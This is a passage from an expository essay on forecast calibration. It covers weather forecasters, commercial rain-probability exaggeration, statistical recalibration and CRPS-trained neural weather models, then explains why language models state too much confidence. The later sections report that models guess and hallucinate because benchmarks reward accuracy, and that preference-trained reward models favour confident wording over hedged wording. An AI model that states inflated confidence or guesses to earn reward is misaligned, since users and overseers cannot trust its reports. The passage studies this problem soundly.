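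Without feedback, average overconfidence (mean stated confidence minus the share of forecasts that were close enough) rose from 29 percentage points in the first half to 38 in the second. With feedback, it stayed at 24. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the second half, when neither group saw outcomes, so the participants had learned something and weren't just trying harder because they knew the answer was coming. But the group that had received feedback was still overconfident in the second half, stating an average confidence of 47% and being right about a quarter of the time. In a second experiment, Niu and Harvey varied how often participants saw outcomes and found that more frequent feedback did not help more.

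Önkal and Muradoğlu found a gain from outcomes in a harder setting. Each week for four weeks, 68 business students in Ankara forecast the price changes of 34 companies on the Istanbul stock exchange, dividing 100% among six ranges that ran from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. One group saw only the closing prices. A second group also saw each price change marked next to their own earlier probabilities. A third group received all of this along with their scores and a comparison of their average probabilities with the observed frequencies. These are the groups' median calibration scores, on which zero is perfect:

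| Feedback | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing prices | 0.061 | 0.369 | 0.106 | 0.035 |
| Price changes beside own forecasts | 0.088 | 0.373 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| Summary of own record | 0.078 | 0.365 | 0.089 | 0.029 |
| None: always one sixth for each range | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.057 |

All three groups finished better calibrated than they began, including the one that saw only prices. However, the last row shows an imaginary forecaster who learns nothing, and that score also improved, from 0.079 to 0.057, so part of the students' gain was luck with the final week's market. Every group also had access to outcomes, because anyone could look up the prices. On the overall score, a version of the Brier score for several ranges where lower is better, only the students who received summaries did better than the imaginary forecaster, with 0.818 against 0.833.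 The other two groups scored 0.882 and 0.891.

The table shows that the students' calibration became four to six times worse in the second week, just after they received their first feedback. The market had changed, and someone who repeated the previous week's frequencies would have scored 0.360, about as badly as the students. Stocks on one exchange tend to rise and fall together, so 34 forecasts for the same week provide much less evidence about a forecaster than 34 forecasts for different weeks.

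Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argued in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who never see outcomes should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard those events as independent. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 50% of the time, and the two are equally likely. The honest probability of heads is 70%. But if a forecaster gives that probability for a hundred tosses without seeing any results, heads will come up about 90 times or about 50 times, and 70% will look wrong either way. A forecaster who watches the tosses soon works out which coin it is and changes the probability. Seeing outcomes can therefore correct a mistaken belief about the world in time to improve later forecasts, which is different from correcting a habit of exaggeration.

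Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced. That seems too pessimistic for rain forecasting. Over several years, a forecaster sees so many different weather situations that shared errors can average out, so a persistent gap between 90% forecasts and how often it actually rains probably reflects a habit.

The same idea may help explain why telling people the outcomes reduces overconfidence in some experiments but not in others. Niu and Harvey reviewed the earlier studies and found that it tended to work when the questions were related, but not when they were unrelated. In one study they describe, by Winman and Juslin, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Those who were told after each answer whether it was right lost their overconfidence by the fourth block of questions, while those who weren't told stayed overconfident.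 Keren gave people outcomes for unrelated general-knowledge questions, and their overconfidence did not change. Niu and Harvey found one exception, a computerized quiz with only ten people in each group.

When questions are related, the answer to one contains information about the next. Weather forecasters predict rain at the same gauge several times a day, so their questions are very closely related. They may therefore have learned more from outcomes than a person or a language model would from answering unrelated questions and seeing the outcomes.

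### Why a score is hard to learn from

People seem to learn little from being told their scores, even though a score combines the outcome with the forecast and so contains more information than the outcome alone. Önkal and Muradoğlu report that Staël von Holstein (1972) and Fischer (1982) gave forecasters their scores under a scoring rule and concluded that this had no effect on performance. The evidence is mixed, though, because Kidd found in 1973 that such feedback could help.

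A forecaster who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.21. So does a forecaster who always says 90% and is right 75% of the time. The first should change nothing and the second should lower their forecasts by 15 points, but neither can tell this from the score alone. A reliability diagram shows forecasters whether to raise or lower their probabilities, and by how much.

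Reinforcement learning also uses a score, but the language model doesn't have to interpret it. The training procedure compares the scores of many outputs that state different levels of confidence, which in effect replaces the counting a person would have to do from memory. So the failure of scores alone to improve human forecasters is weak evidence about whether a calibration reward would work.

### Bridge players and physicians

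Quick outcomes alone do not ensure good calibration. In a 1987 study by Keren, bridge players stated the probability that a contract (the number of tricks one side has undertaken to win) would succeed, and learned the answer within minutes. Experts were close to calibrated, and Stone and Opel cite them alongside weather forecasters as examples of good expert judgment. Amateurs were overconfident, although they learned the results just as quickly. The experts had played far more hands, and serious players also review their results afterwards, so the experts may have had something closer to performance feedback.

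Physicians are the usual contrast to weather forecasters. In a 1981 study, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead had physicians judge the probability of pneumonia after a physical examination, and their probabilities were far too high. Poor feedback could explain this, since a physician who treats a cough and sends the patient home may never find out whether it was pneumonia, and the patients who come back are not a fair sample. But missing a case of pneumonia is also usually worse than suspecting one that isn't there, so a physician has a reason to lean toward high numbers even with perfect feedback. Comparisons between professions can't separate these explanations, because the professions differ in too many ways.

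### What calibration feedback does not teach

Relabeling forecasts leaves their resolution unchanged, so calibration and resolution should need separate training. Stone and Opel tested this in art history. They gave one group of participants performance feedback, another group what they call environmental feedback (information about the subject itself), and a control group neither. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. Environmental feedback improved resolution but increased overconfidence, perhaps because participants overestimated how much they had learned.

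Earlier results had suggested that training people in a subject also improves their calibration. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed people samples of European and American handwriting. Trained participants told the two apart 71% of the time, compared with 51% for untrained ones, and were also better calibrated. But people are generally most overconfident on hard questions, and the training had made the questions easier. Someone who always states 80% confidence becomes perfectly calibrated when their accuracy reaches 80%, even if they have learned nothing about confidence. A stronger language model could likewise appear better calibrated than a weaker one only because it gets more answers right.

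Two results don't fit a clean separation. Sharp, Cutler and Penrod found in 1988 that performance feedback improved resolution and left calibration unchanged. Their participants had to produce their own answers, as a language model usually does, instead of choosing between two. Stone and Opel suspect a statistical artifact. The participants skipped more than a third of the questions, which left few judgments per person, and the feedback may have led them to use more distinct probabilities, which raises measured resolution even if nobody gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the Istanbul experiment, the students who received summaries also became slightly better at separating price changes that happened from those that didn't. Their average probability for the range that occurred was 1.6 percentage points higher than for the others in the first week and 3.2 points higher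 in the last, but the difference was negative for two weeks in between.

The safest way to change calibration is therefore to show people their stated probabilities next to the observed frequencies, over many similar cases with a fixed definition of the event. Resolution has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as rain, football or painting. Subject training increased overconfidence in Stone and Opel's study, so anyone who provides both calibration feedback and subject training should check calibration again after the subject training, because the earlier correction may no longer be large enough.

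## Distorted incentives and statistical correction in weather forecasting

Forecasters with practice, feedback and good data may still issue poorly calibrated forecasts if their employer cares about something besides how well the forecasts score. Commercial weather companies are the best-documented example, because anyone can compare their published probabilities with rain gauge readings.

### The Weather Channel's record

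In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim checked the company's rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States against observations from nearby weather stations. From November 2004 to January 2006, they copied 169,163 rain probabilities from the company's website, for the same day and up to nine days ahead. Each forecast covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.

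| Days ahead | Average forecast | Observed frequency | Improvement over base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2% | 18.0% | 36% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 21.2% | 32% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% | 16% |
| 6 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 5% |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% | −12% |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% | −8% |

The same-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by 5 percentage points on average, and most of this came from forecasts of 20%. The company gave a 20% chance of rain on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them. If 20% had been the right probability, the figure for a sample of that size would almost always be between 18.5% and 21.5%. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

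The company's method of calculation can't explain the excess. The company published the highest probability for any single hour in the 12-hour window. The chance of rain at some time in the window is at least that high, so this method should have made the forecasts too low.

At long range, The Weather Channel's forecasts were overconfident. Eight days ahead, the company forecast a 60% chance of rain on 4,082 occasions and 50% on only 95. Nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time whatever the forecast, so a forecast of 60% was at least 28 points too high. At both ranges, always forecasting the base rate would have given a better Brier score. Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel told Bickel and Kim that the company's forecasters rarely changed anything beyond six days, so these numbers came almost straight from a computer.

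### Seven million forecasts

In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim extended the comparison to 7,095,591 forecasts for 753 stations from November 2008 through October 2009. The forecasts came from The Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and CustomWeather, a smaller company. One day ahead, The Weather Channel's probabilities of 20% and below were again badly calibrated, and did worse than forecasting the base rate would have. The National Weather Service's forecasts of 10% and 20% were well calibrated, but its forecasts between 40% and 80% were too low.

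The long-range results were also confirmed. CustomWeather's forecasts were worse than simply forecasting the base rate at seven or more days ahead, and The Weather Channel's were worse at eight or more. CustomWeather's founder explained that the firm's data for those days included no usable probabilities, so the firm derived them from predicted rainfall.

Bickel and colleagues report that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting 50% because it thought viewers would take that to mean the forecaster didn't know. They concluded that this policy significantly degraded the forecasts. The direct effect on the score should be small, since announcing 60% when you believe 50% raises the expected Brier penalty only from 0.25 to 0.26. Announcing 60% when the real chance is 30% raises the penalty nine times as much, and that seems to have been the bigger problem in long-range forecasts.

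Averaged over all lead times, however, all three providers' rain probabilities were too low, by 6.6 percentage points for the National Weather Service, 3.1 for CustomWeather and 1.4 for The Weather Channel. The National Weather Service figure is partly an artifact, because its website did not display probabilities of 0% or, outside the western states, 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. The data show clear exaggeration only in one company's low probabilities, so they don't support the common belief that commercial forecasters exaggerate rain across the board.

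### Did the company exaggerate on purpose?

The usual explanation for the bias toward rain comes from the statistician Nate Silver. Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, quotes Silver's argument that viewers hardly mind when a forecast of rain is followed by sunshine, but blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Rose told Silver that if the forecasts had no such bias, "we'd probably be in trouble." Econlib quotes a passage from Silver's book in which he calls the exaggeration deliberate and says the company admits it. ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) gives the same motive and also accuses AccuWeather, which neither of the two studies covered.

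Bickel and Kim measured the gap between 20% and 5.5%, but not what any forecaster believed. Based on letters from Rose, they attribute the gap to the way the company edited its forecasts. Forecasters did not edit probabilities directly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the underlying numbers as little as possible to fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so a dry description fit 20% as well as 5%.

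A little algebra helps to compare the two explanations. Suppose a forecaster faces the Brier penalty, except that rain counts *a* times as heavily as dry weather because of the complaints. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is *q* and announces *p* then expects a penalty of

*aq*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest at *p* = *aq*/(*aq* + 1 − *q*). If *a* is about 4.3, a forecaster who believes 5.5% should announce 20%, exactly as observed. But the same forecaster should announce 74% when believing 40%, and The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts in that range were accurate. The editing software explains this pattern more easily. Viewers who complain only when it rains after a forecast that sounded dry could also produce it, and a company that feared complaints would have had little reason to fix the software.

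Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein analyzed this kind of problem in 1967. As Jolliffe and Stephenson recount, they used "hedging" to mean announcing a probability other than the one the forecaster believes. The linear score rewards hedging toward 0% or 100%, and a penalty that counts errors more heavily when it rains rewards hedging upward. A weather service can replace a linear score with the Brier score, but incentives that come from its audience are harder to remove.

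### When a miss is dangerous

Forecasters can have reasons other than commercial pressure to overstate a risk. In *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, Keith and Mason studied Australian airport forecasters, who give yes-or-no forecasts of whether cloud and visibility will be bad enough to require aircraft to carry extra fuel. For a trial, the forecasters at Townsville, Melbourne and Sydney also recorded a probability, to the nearest 10%, for times 1 to 18 hours ahead.

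The Melbourne forecasters said yes whenever they thought the chance was about 2% or more. For a flight from Singapore, Qantas put the cost of a false alarm at $1,390 and the cost of a miss at $10,535. The best threshold is therefore 1,390/(1,390 + 10,535), or 11.7%. Keith and Mason estimated that forecast errors cost an average of $231 per flight at the forecasters' threshold and would cost $128 at the best one. They attributed the low threshold to how forecasters thought about the consequences of a miss.

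Saying yes at 2% is a decision about risk and doesn't show that anyone's probabilities were wrong. For a short flight from Sydney the best threshold was 0.8%, so the Melbourne forecasters were not cautious enough for that flight. But their stated probabilities were also too high: where they wrote about 12%, the real chance was closer to 7%. Still, most of the loss came from forcing the forecast into a yes or no. Using even these inflated probabilities with the right threshold would have cut the average cost for the Singapore flight to $135, nearly as low as with perfectly calibrated ones.

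A small experiment found that showing forecasters a probability can reduce their caution. In *The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts*, Joslyn, Pak and colleagues asked ten atmospheric science students to decide when to warn boaters of high winds near Seattle. When a computer model's estimated chance of high winds was below 10%, the students issued warnings 23% of the time without seeing the estimate and 12% of the time with it. When the estimated chance was above 90%, they issued warnings 81% of the time without seeing the estimate and 88% of the time with it.

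### Correcting forecasts with past results

A user who knows The Weather Channel's record can read its same-day 20% forecast as 5.5%. Adjusting probabilities with a correction fitted to past results is called post-hoc recalibration. Epstein's formula, which combines initial trust in a forecaster with the observed record, gives the same answer here because 4,930 cases outweigh almost any initial trust. Developers use similar corrections on language models as an alternative to training them with a different reward.

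Recalibration can't add resolution. If CustomWeather had recalibrated its forecasts for seven or more days ahead, nearly all of them would have become the base rate, because the original numbers had almost nothing to do with whether it rained. A correction also applies only to the forecaster or system it was estimated from, and only while that forecaster or system keeps working in the same way. A new version of The Weather Channel's editing software could have made the old correction wrong.

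Weather services built this kind of correction into their forecasts around 1970. Physics-based computer models predict pressure, wind and humidity over a coarse grid, but a forecaster needs the chance of rain at a particular gauge. Glahn's *Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting* describes the first solution, called "perfect prog". Statisticians derived equations relating observed conditions higher in the atmosphere to observed weather on the ground, then put the models' predictions into those equations as if they were observations.

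The predictions weren't perfect, and the resulting probabilities were overconfident. They varied about as much at long range as at short range, when they should have moved toward the base rate as the model's predictions became less accurate. Model output statistics (MOS) solves this by fitting the equations to the model's past predictions. If the model has often predicted 80% humidity two days ahead, statisticians can count how often rain followed. When the model's predictions at that range are poor, the fitted equations give them little weight and the probabilities stay near the base rate.

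The Weather Bureau started its first MOS product in 1968, for the eastern United States, and a national one for the probability of precipitation on January 1, 1972. The usual method was linear regression, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0. Ordinary regression chooses the equation with the smallest squared error, so the Bureau's statisticians were in effect minimizing the Brier score over past forecasts. The method sometimes produces a probability below 0% or above 100%, which they changed to 0% or 100%.

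### What forecasters did with the guidance

In the winter of 1972–73, Murphy and Winkler tested how this guidance affected forecasters. Nine forecasters at Great Falls, Montana, and six at Seattle gave one probability of rain after looking at everything except the MOS forecast, and a second after seeing that too. On average, they moved about a fifth of the way toward the guidance, and their scores barely changed.

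Whether the forecasters should have moved further toward the guidance depended on the office. The guidance scored slightly better than the forecasters at Great Falls and slightly worse at Seattle, where its average probability was 43% and theirs was 35%. The forecasters also saw the guidance only after studying all the other maps and reports, when they had less to learn from one more source. They might have changed their forecasts more if they had seen it first.

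The longer record suggests that people did add something. Dallavalle and Dagostaro compared local forecasts with the official guidance at 80 stations from 1966 to 2004 in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*. The local rain forecasts were usually somewhat better, but the forecasters had seen the guidance, so the two were not independent. By the end, the guidance for 36 to 48 hours ahead had been better than the local forecasts in three seasons, including the last two winters of the record. Both had improved so much that local forecasts for the second day were about as good as those for the first day had been 20 years earlier.

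### Ensembles and why they are too narrow

MOS estimates uncertainty from past errors, but some days are harder to predict than others. Meteorologists use an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty of today's forecast. They run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, all consistent with what they know about the current weather. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain, the raw probability is 30%. Wilks traces the method to a 1969 paper by Epstein.

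Raw ensembles are typically overconfident because their forecasts vary too little. The runs usually share one set of equations, so they share its errors. If the model makes the air over a valley too dry, all 50 runs may predict no rain when it does rain. The starting conditions may also vary too little to reflect the uncertainty about the current weather.

Two checks show whether an ensemble is too narrow. The first divides the spread of the runs by the typical error of their average. The ratio should be 1, and a lower value means the ensemble is too narrow. The second is a rank histogram, for which meteorologists sort the runs from lowest to highest and record where the actual value falls. With nine runs there are ten possible positions, and each should occur 10% of the time. If the actual value is below or above all nine runs much more than 20% of the time, the ensemble is too narrow.

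Statisticians can recalibrate an ensemble by applying the idea behind MOS to its width as well as its center. For temperature, they might replace the runs with a bell curve whose mean is *α* + *β* × (ensemble mean) and whose variance is *γ* + *δ* × (ensemble variance), choosing the four constants that would have given past forecasts the best score. *γ* keeps the curve from becoming too narrow when the runs agree by chance. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) states the aim as the narrowest forecast that remains calibrated, which is nearly what the Western Region told its forecasters in 1966.

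### Training directly on a proper score

For a quantity such as temperature, the usual choice of score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It grew out of a score for several categories that Epstein published in 1969 and Murphy showed to be proper. If *F*(*y*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at or below *y*, and *x* is the actual temperature, then

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*y*) − 1{*y* ≥ *x*}]² d*y*,

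where 1{*y* ≥ *x*} is 1 if *y* is at least *x* and 0 otherwise. For each threshold *y*, the squared term is an ordinary Brier penalty for the event "at or below *y*". The CRPS adds these penalties up over every possible threshold.

*Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives the version for an ensemble of *N* runs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ:

CRPS = (average distance between a run and the actual value) − ½ × (average distance between two runs),

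where the second average covers all *N*² pairs, including each run paired with itself. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards spread. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 18°C or 22°C. An ensemble with both of its runs at 20°C scores 2 whichever happens. Runs at 18°C and 22°C score 1, while runs at 16°C and 24°C score 2 again. The score is therefore worse for an ensemble that is too narrow or too wide. With a single run there is no spread to reward, and the CRPS is just the absolute error.

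Neural weather models learn to predict the weather from decades of past data instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Developers can use the CRPS as the training objective. The network produces several different forecasts for the same case, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve their combined score. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes one such model and reports that the method can produce a highly skilful ensemble. Although the developers trained the model only on short-range forecasts, its forecasts two to six weeks ahead had smaller biases than those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' operational system.

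The best calibration figures come from a more recent model, which *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) tested as a nine-run ensemble on the weather of 2020. From the third day on, the ratio of spread to error was within 4% of 1 for every quantity tested, and the rank histograms were close to flat. The network reached this calibration by training on a score, although human forecasters seem to learn little from being told theirs.

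A comparison within one project also favors the CRPS. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compared an ensemble from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic weather maps, with one from a separate model trained on the CRPS using the method behind Google DeepMind's FGN. The diffusion ensemble's spread was too narrow for many quantities and lead times, while the CRPS ensemble's spread was much closer to correct. The two models differed in more than their training score, so the score may not explain all of the improvement. The diffusion model also produced sharper and more coherent storms, which matters for forecasting hail and flash floods.

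Training on a proper score doesn't guarantee calibration, as *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* notes. Training may never produce the forecasts with the best expected score, or may produce them only for the years in the training data. Calibration can also change within a single forecast. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a neural ensemble whose spread was 43% to 68% of its error at the starting time, depending on the quantity, and 91% to 110% by the next day.

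Forecasts can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for extremes, the rare events that people most need to know about. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) therefore checks the extremes separately. *RainFlow* (2026), which estimates rainfall from satellite images, focuses the score itself on extremes by using a version of the CRPS that counts only the thresholds above a chosen amount of rain and is still proper. Scoring only the days on which heavy rain fell would not be safe, because a forecaster who knew this rule would do best by always predicting heavy rain.

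## Why language models state too much confidence

Pre-training uses the logarithmic score, which is a proper score, so the probabilities language models give to the next word should be calibrated. But when a user asks a finished model how confident it is in an answer, the number it gives is usually far too high. Pre-training never scores that number against whether the answer is right, and the rewards developers use afterwards often ignore it or favor high values.

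### What pre-training calibrates

A model whose probabilities are too extreme can improve its logarithmic score without learning any new facts. Suppose it answers many questions that each have two possible answers. It always gives one answer a probability of 90%, but that answer is right only 75% of the time. Its average penalty under the logarithmic score is 0.65. Lowering the 90% to 75% would reduce the penalty to 0.56. Pre-training consists of small adjustments that reduce this penalty, so it should eventually make this one.

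Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a short proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training data. The gap between the two frequencies equals the rate at which the penalty changes as all those probabilities are scaled up or down together. If that rate isn't zero, a small rescaling would reduce the penalty, so a well-trained model should have almost no gap. A small gap is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it concerns only one threshold.

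Early measurements agreed with the theory. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cite a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that pre-trained models are calibrated in practice. Kadavath and colleagues also showed that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers, for example through the probability a model gives to the word "True" when it is shown its answer again. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities for the options A to D on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

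Reinforcement learning uses these probabilities to pick answers and rewards the right ones. Suppose the evidence gives option B a 60% chance of being right and option C a 40% chance. Under the logarithmic score, a model does best by giving B 60%. If it then picks its answers at random with those probabilities, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), whereas always picking B would make it right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the probability of B toward 100%, just as a linear score pushes a forecaster toward certainty.

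The argument about pre-training applies to any model that learns to predict text in this way, so the finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training should still hold for newer models. The finding that post-training made its calibration worse depends on how a developer carries out post-training, so it is weak evidence about any particular model from 2026.

### From internal probabilities to written confidence

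Even a perfectly calibrated pre-trained model will state falsehoods. If someone's birthday doesn't appear in the training data, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. But to answer, it has to pick one date, and its reply leaves out the probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

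Researchers call plausible falsehoods from language models hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that the share of arbitrary facts a calibrated pre-trained model gets wrong should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should give a wrong date at least about 20% of the time. Post-training can remove these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know" instead.

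If we ask the model to write its confidence next to the date, pre-training won't have calibrated that number either. When a person writes "I'm 90% sure" in the training text, the model gets a good score for predicting "90", whether or not the person was right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models therefore learn how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. Since people are often overconfident, a model that imitates them perfectly could be overconfident too.

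*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion weights), post-trained to follow instructions, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the user only asks for a percentage. Rewording the request can change the stated confidence a lot, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) finds in its review of earlier work that no way of asking works best in every case.

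A language model often contains better information about whether its answer is right than its stated confidence reflects. Its internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for a direction in which this list changes as answers become more likely to be right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found such a direction, and another that tracks the stated confidence. The two were at right angles, so the state can change along one without changing along the other. The researchers then read off the internal estimate of correctness and altered the state as the model wrote, so that the stated confidence matched the estimate. This substantially reduced calibration error in every model they tested. For these models, at least, the overconfidence arose partly because the stated confidence didn't reflect information already in the network, and training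 might correct that more easily than a lack of information.

Older comparisons of written confidence and token probabilities look contradictory because the first can be better calibrated while the second has better resolution. Research from 2023 found that written confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models, although it is still too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that the spread of the token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the written number does.

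### Why guessing pays

A correctness reward gives an abstention the same 0 points as an error, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and scores better on average if there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations survive post-training. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, score answers the same way. Of ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave little.

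OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Ranking the two by accuracy favors o4-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. The percentage of correct answers was also misleading for Finley's tornado forecasts.

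Kalai and colleagues propose that a benchmark should state a confidence target *t* in each question. The instructions say that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model is right with probability *q*, answering has an expected score of

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. Take a guess with a 60% chance of being right:

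| Target *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

At a target of 0.75, the model should therefore abstain. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty there as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.) The rule has the same form as the builder's rule for covering fresh concrete.

One target reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below it, but many targets together reveal the number. In an equivalent version of the rule, abstaining earns *t* points and an error costs nothing. Suppose *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence *c* is above *t*. With *y* equal to 1 if its best answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, its average score is

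½[1 + *y* − (*c* − *y*)²].

The last term is the Brier penalty. A model scores best when *c* equals its real chance of being right, and developers can also use this kind of score as a training reward.

To test whether stating the scoring would change developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple remedy for hallucination to four leading models of the time. The model answers each question twice, then compares the two answers and abstains if they are inconsistent. These are the results on SimpleQA, first by ordinary accuracy and then with an announced cost of 1 point per error:

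| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with remedy | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 1 with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy lowered every model's accuracy but improved its score once wrong answers were penalized. The models also abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although the instructions were to answer only when more than 75% confident.

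This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful remedy, but weaker evidence that they cause overconfidence. There is some reason to doubt that they are the whole cause. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions when most benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining, so developers evidently can accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model might learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't.

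The argument also explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that a correctness reward has no bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence, because the reward does not depend on stated confidence. It therefore leaves the model's existing tendency in place, and something else must explain why that tendency is to state high confidence.

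### Rewards learned from human preferences

Human preferences are a plausible cause of overconfidence. For tasks without an answer key, developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Its score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument about guessing to this kind of training. If raters prefer confident and fluent answers, the language model can get a higher reward by sounding sure than by being right.

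*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on pairs of identical answers from a standard test set, one with a high confidence score added and the other with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the test set marked the answer as better or worse, so they were rewarding the stated confidence itself.

This comparison can't show whether the reward models rewarded high confidence or penalized low confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) separates the two by including plain statements. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with emphatic wording such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and statements with hedged wording such as "I think" −1.86. The human choices similarly showed no preference for emphatic answers but a bias against hedged ones. The pressure is therefore mainly against expressing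 doubt. Managers at The Weather Channel avoided forecasts of 50% because they believed their audience would dislike similar expressions of doubt.

The same paper found that models trained on human preferences used more emphatic than hedged wording, while base models and those trained only to follow instructions did the opposite, which suggests that preference training introduced the habit. Both papers tested reward models from 2024 or earlier, and developers could have removed the bias since then, for example by rewarding low confidence on wrong answers. The results are better evidence of how the habit arose than of how strong it is in current models.

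### The gap in 2026

The largest public record of stated confidence comes from a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and a second model checks the answer against the key. Scale Labs reports a calibration error that resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. It is the square root of the reliability term in the Brier score, in percentage points. On this scale, the Philadelphia forecasters had an error of 2 for rain 12 to 24 hours ahead and 6 for rain 36 to 48 hours ahead. In May 2026, *Humanity's Last Exam* listed these results for language models, to which the last column adds the sum of the other two:

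| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

The stronger models have much lower calibration error, but this could be because they give more right answers while stating roughly the same high confidence. The sum in the last column is an upper limit on a model's average stated confidence, because the calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. This limit is about the same for the models that got 4% right as for those that got more than 40% right, as one would expect if average confidence had barely changed.

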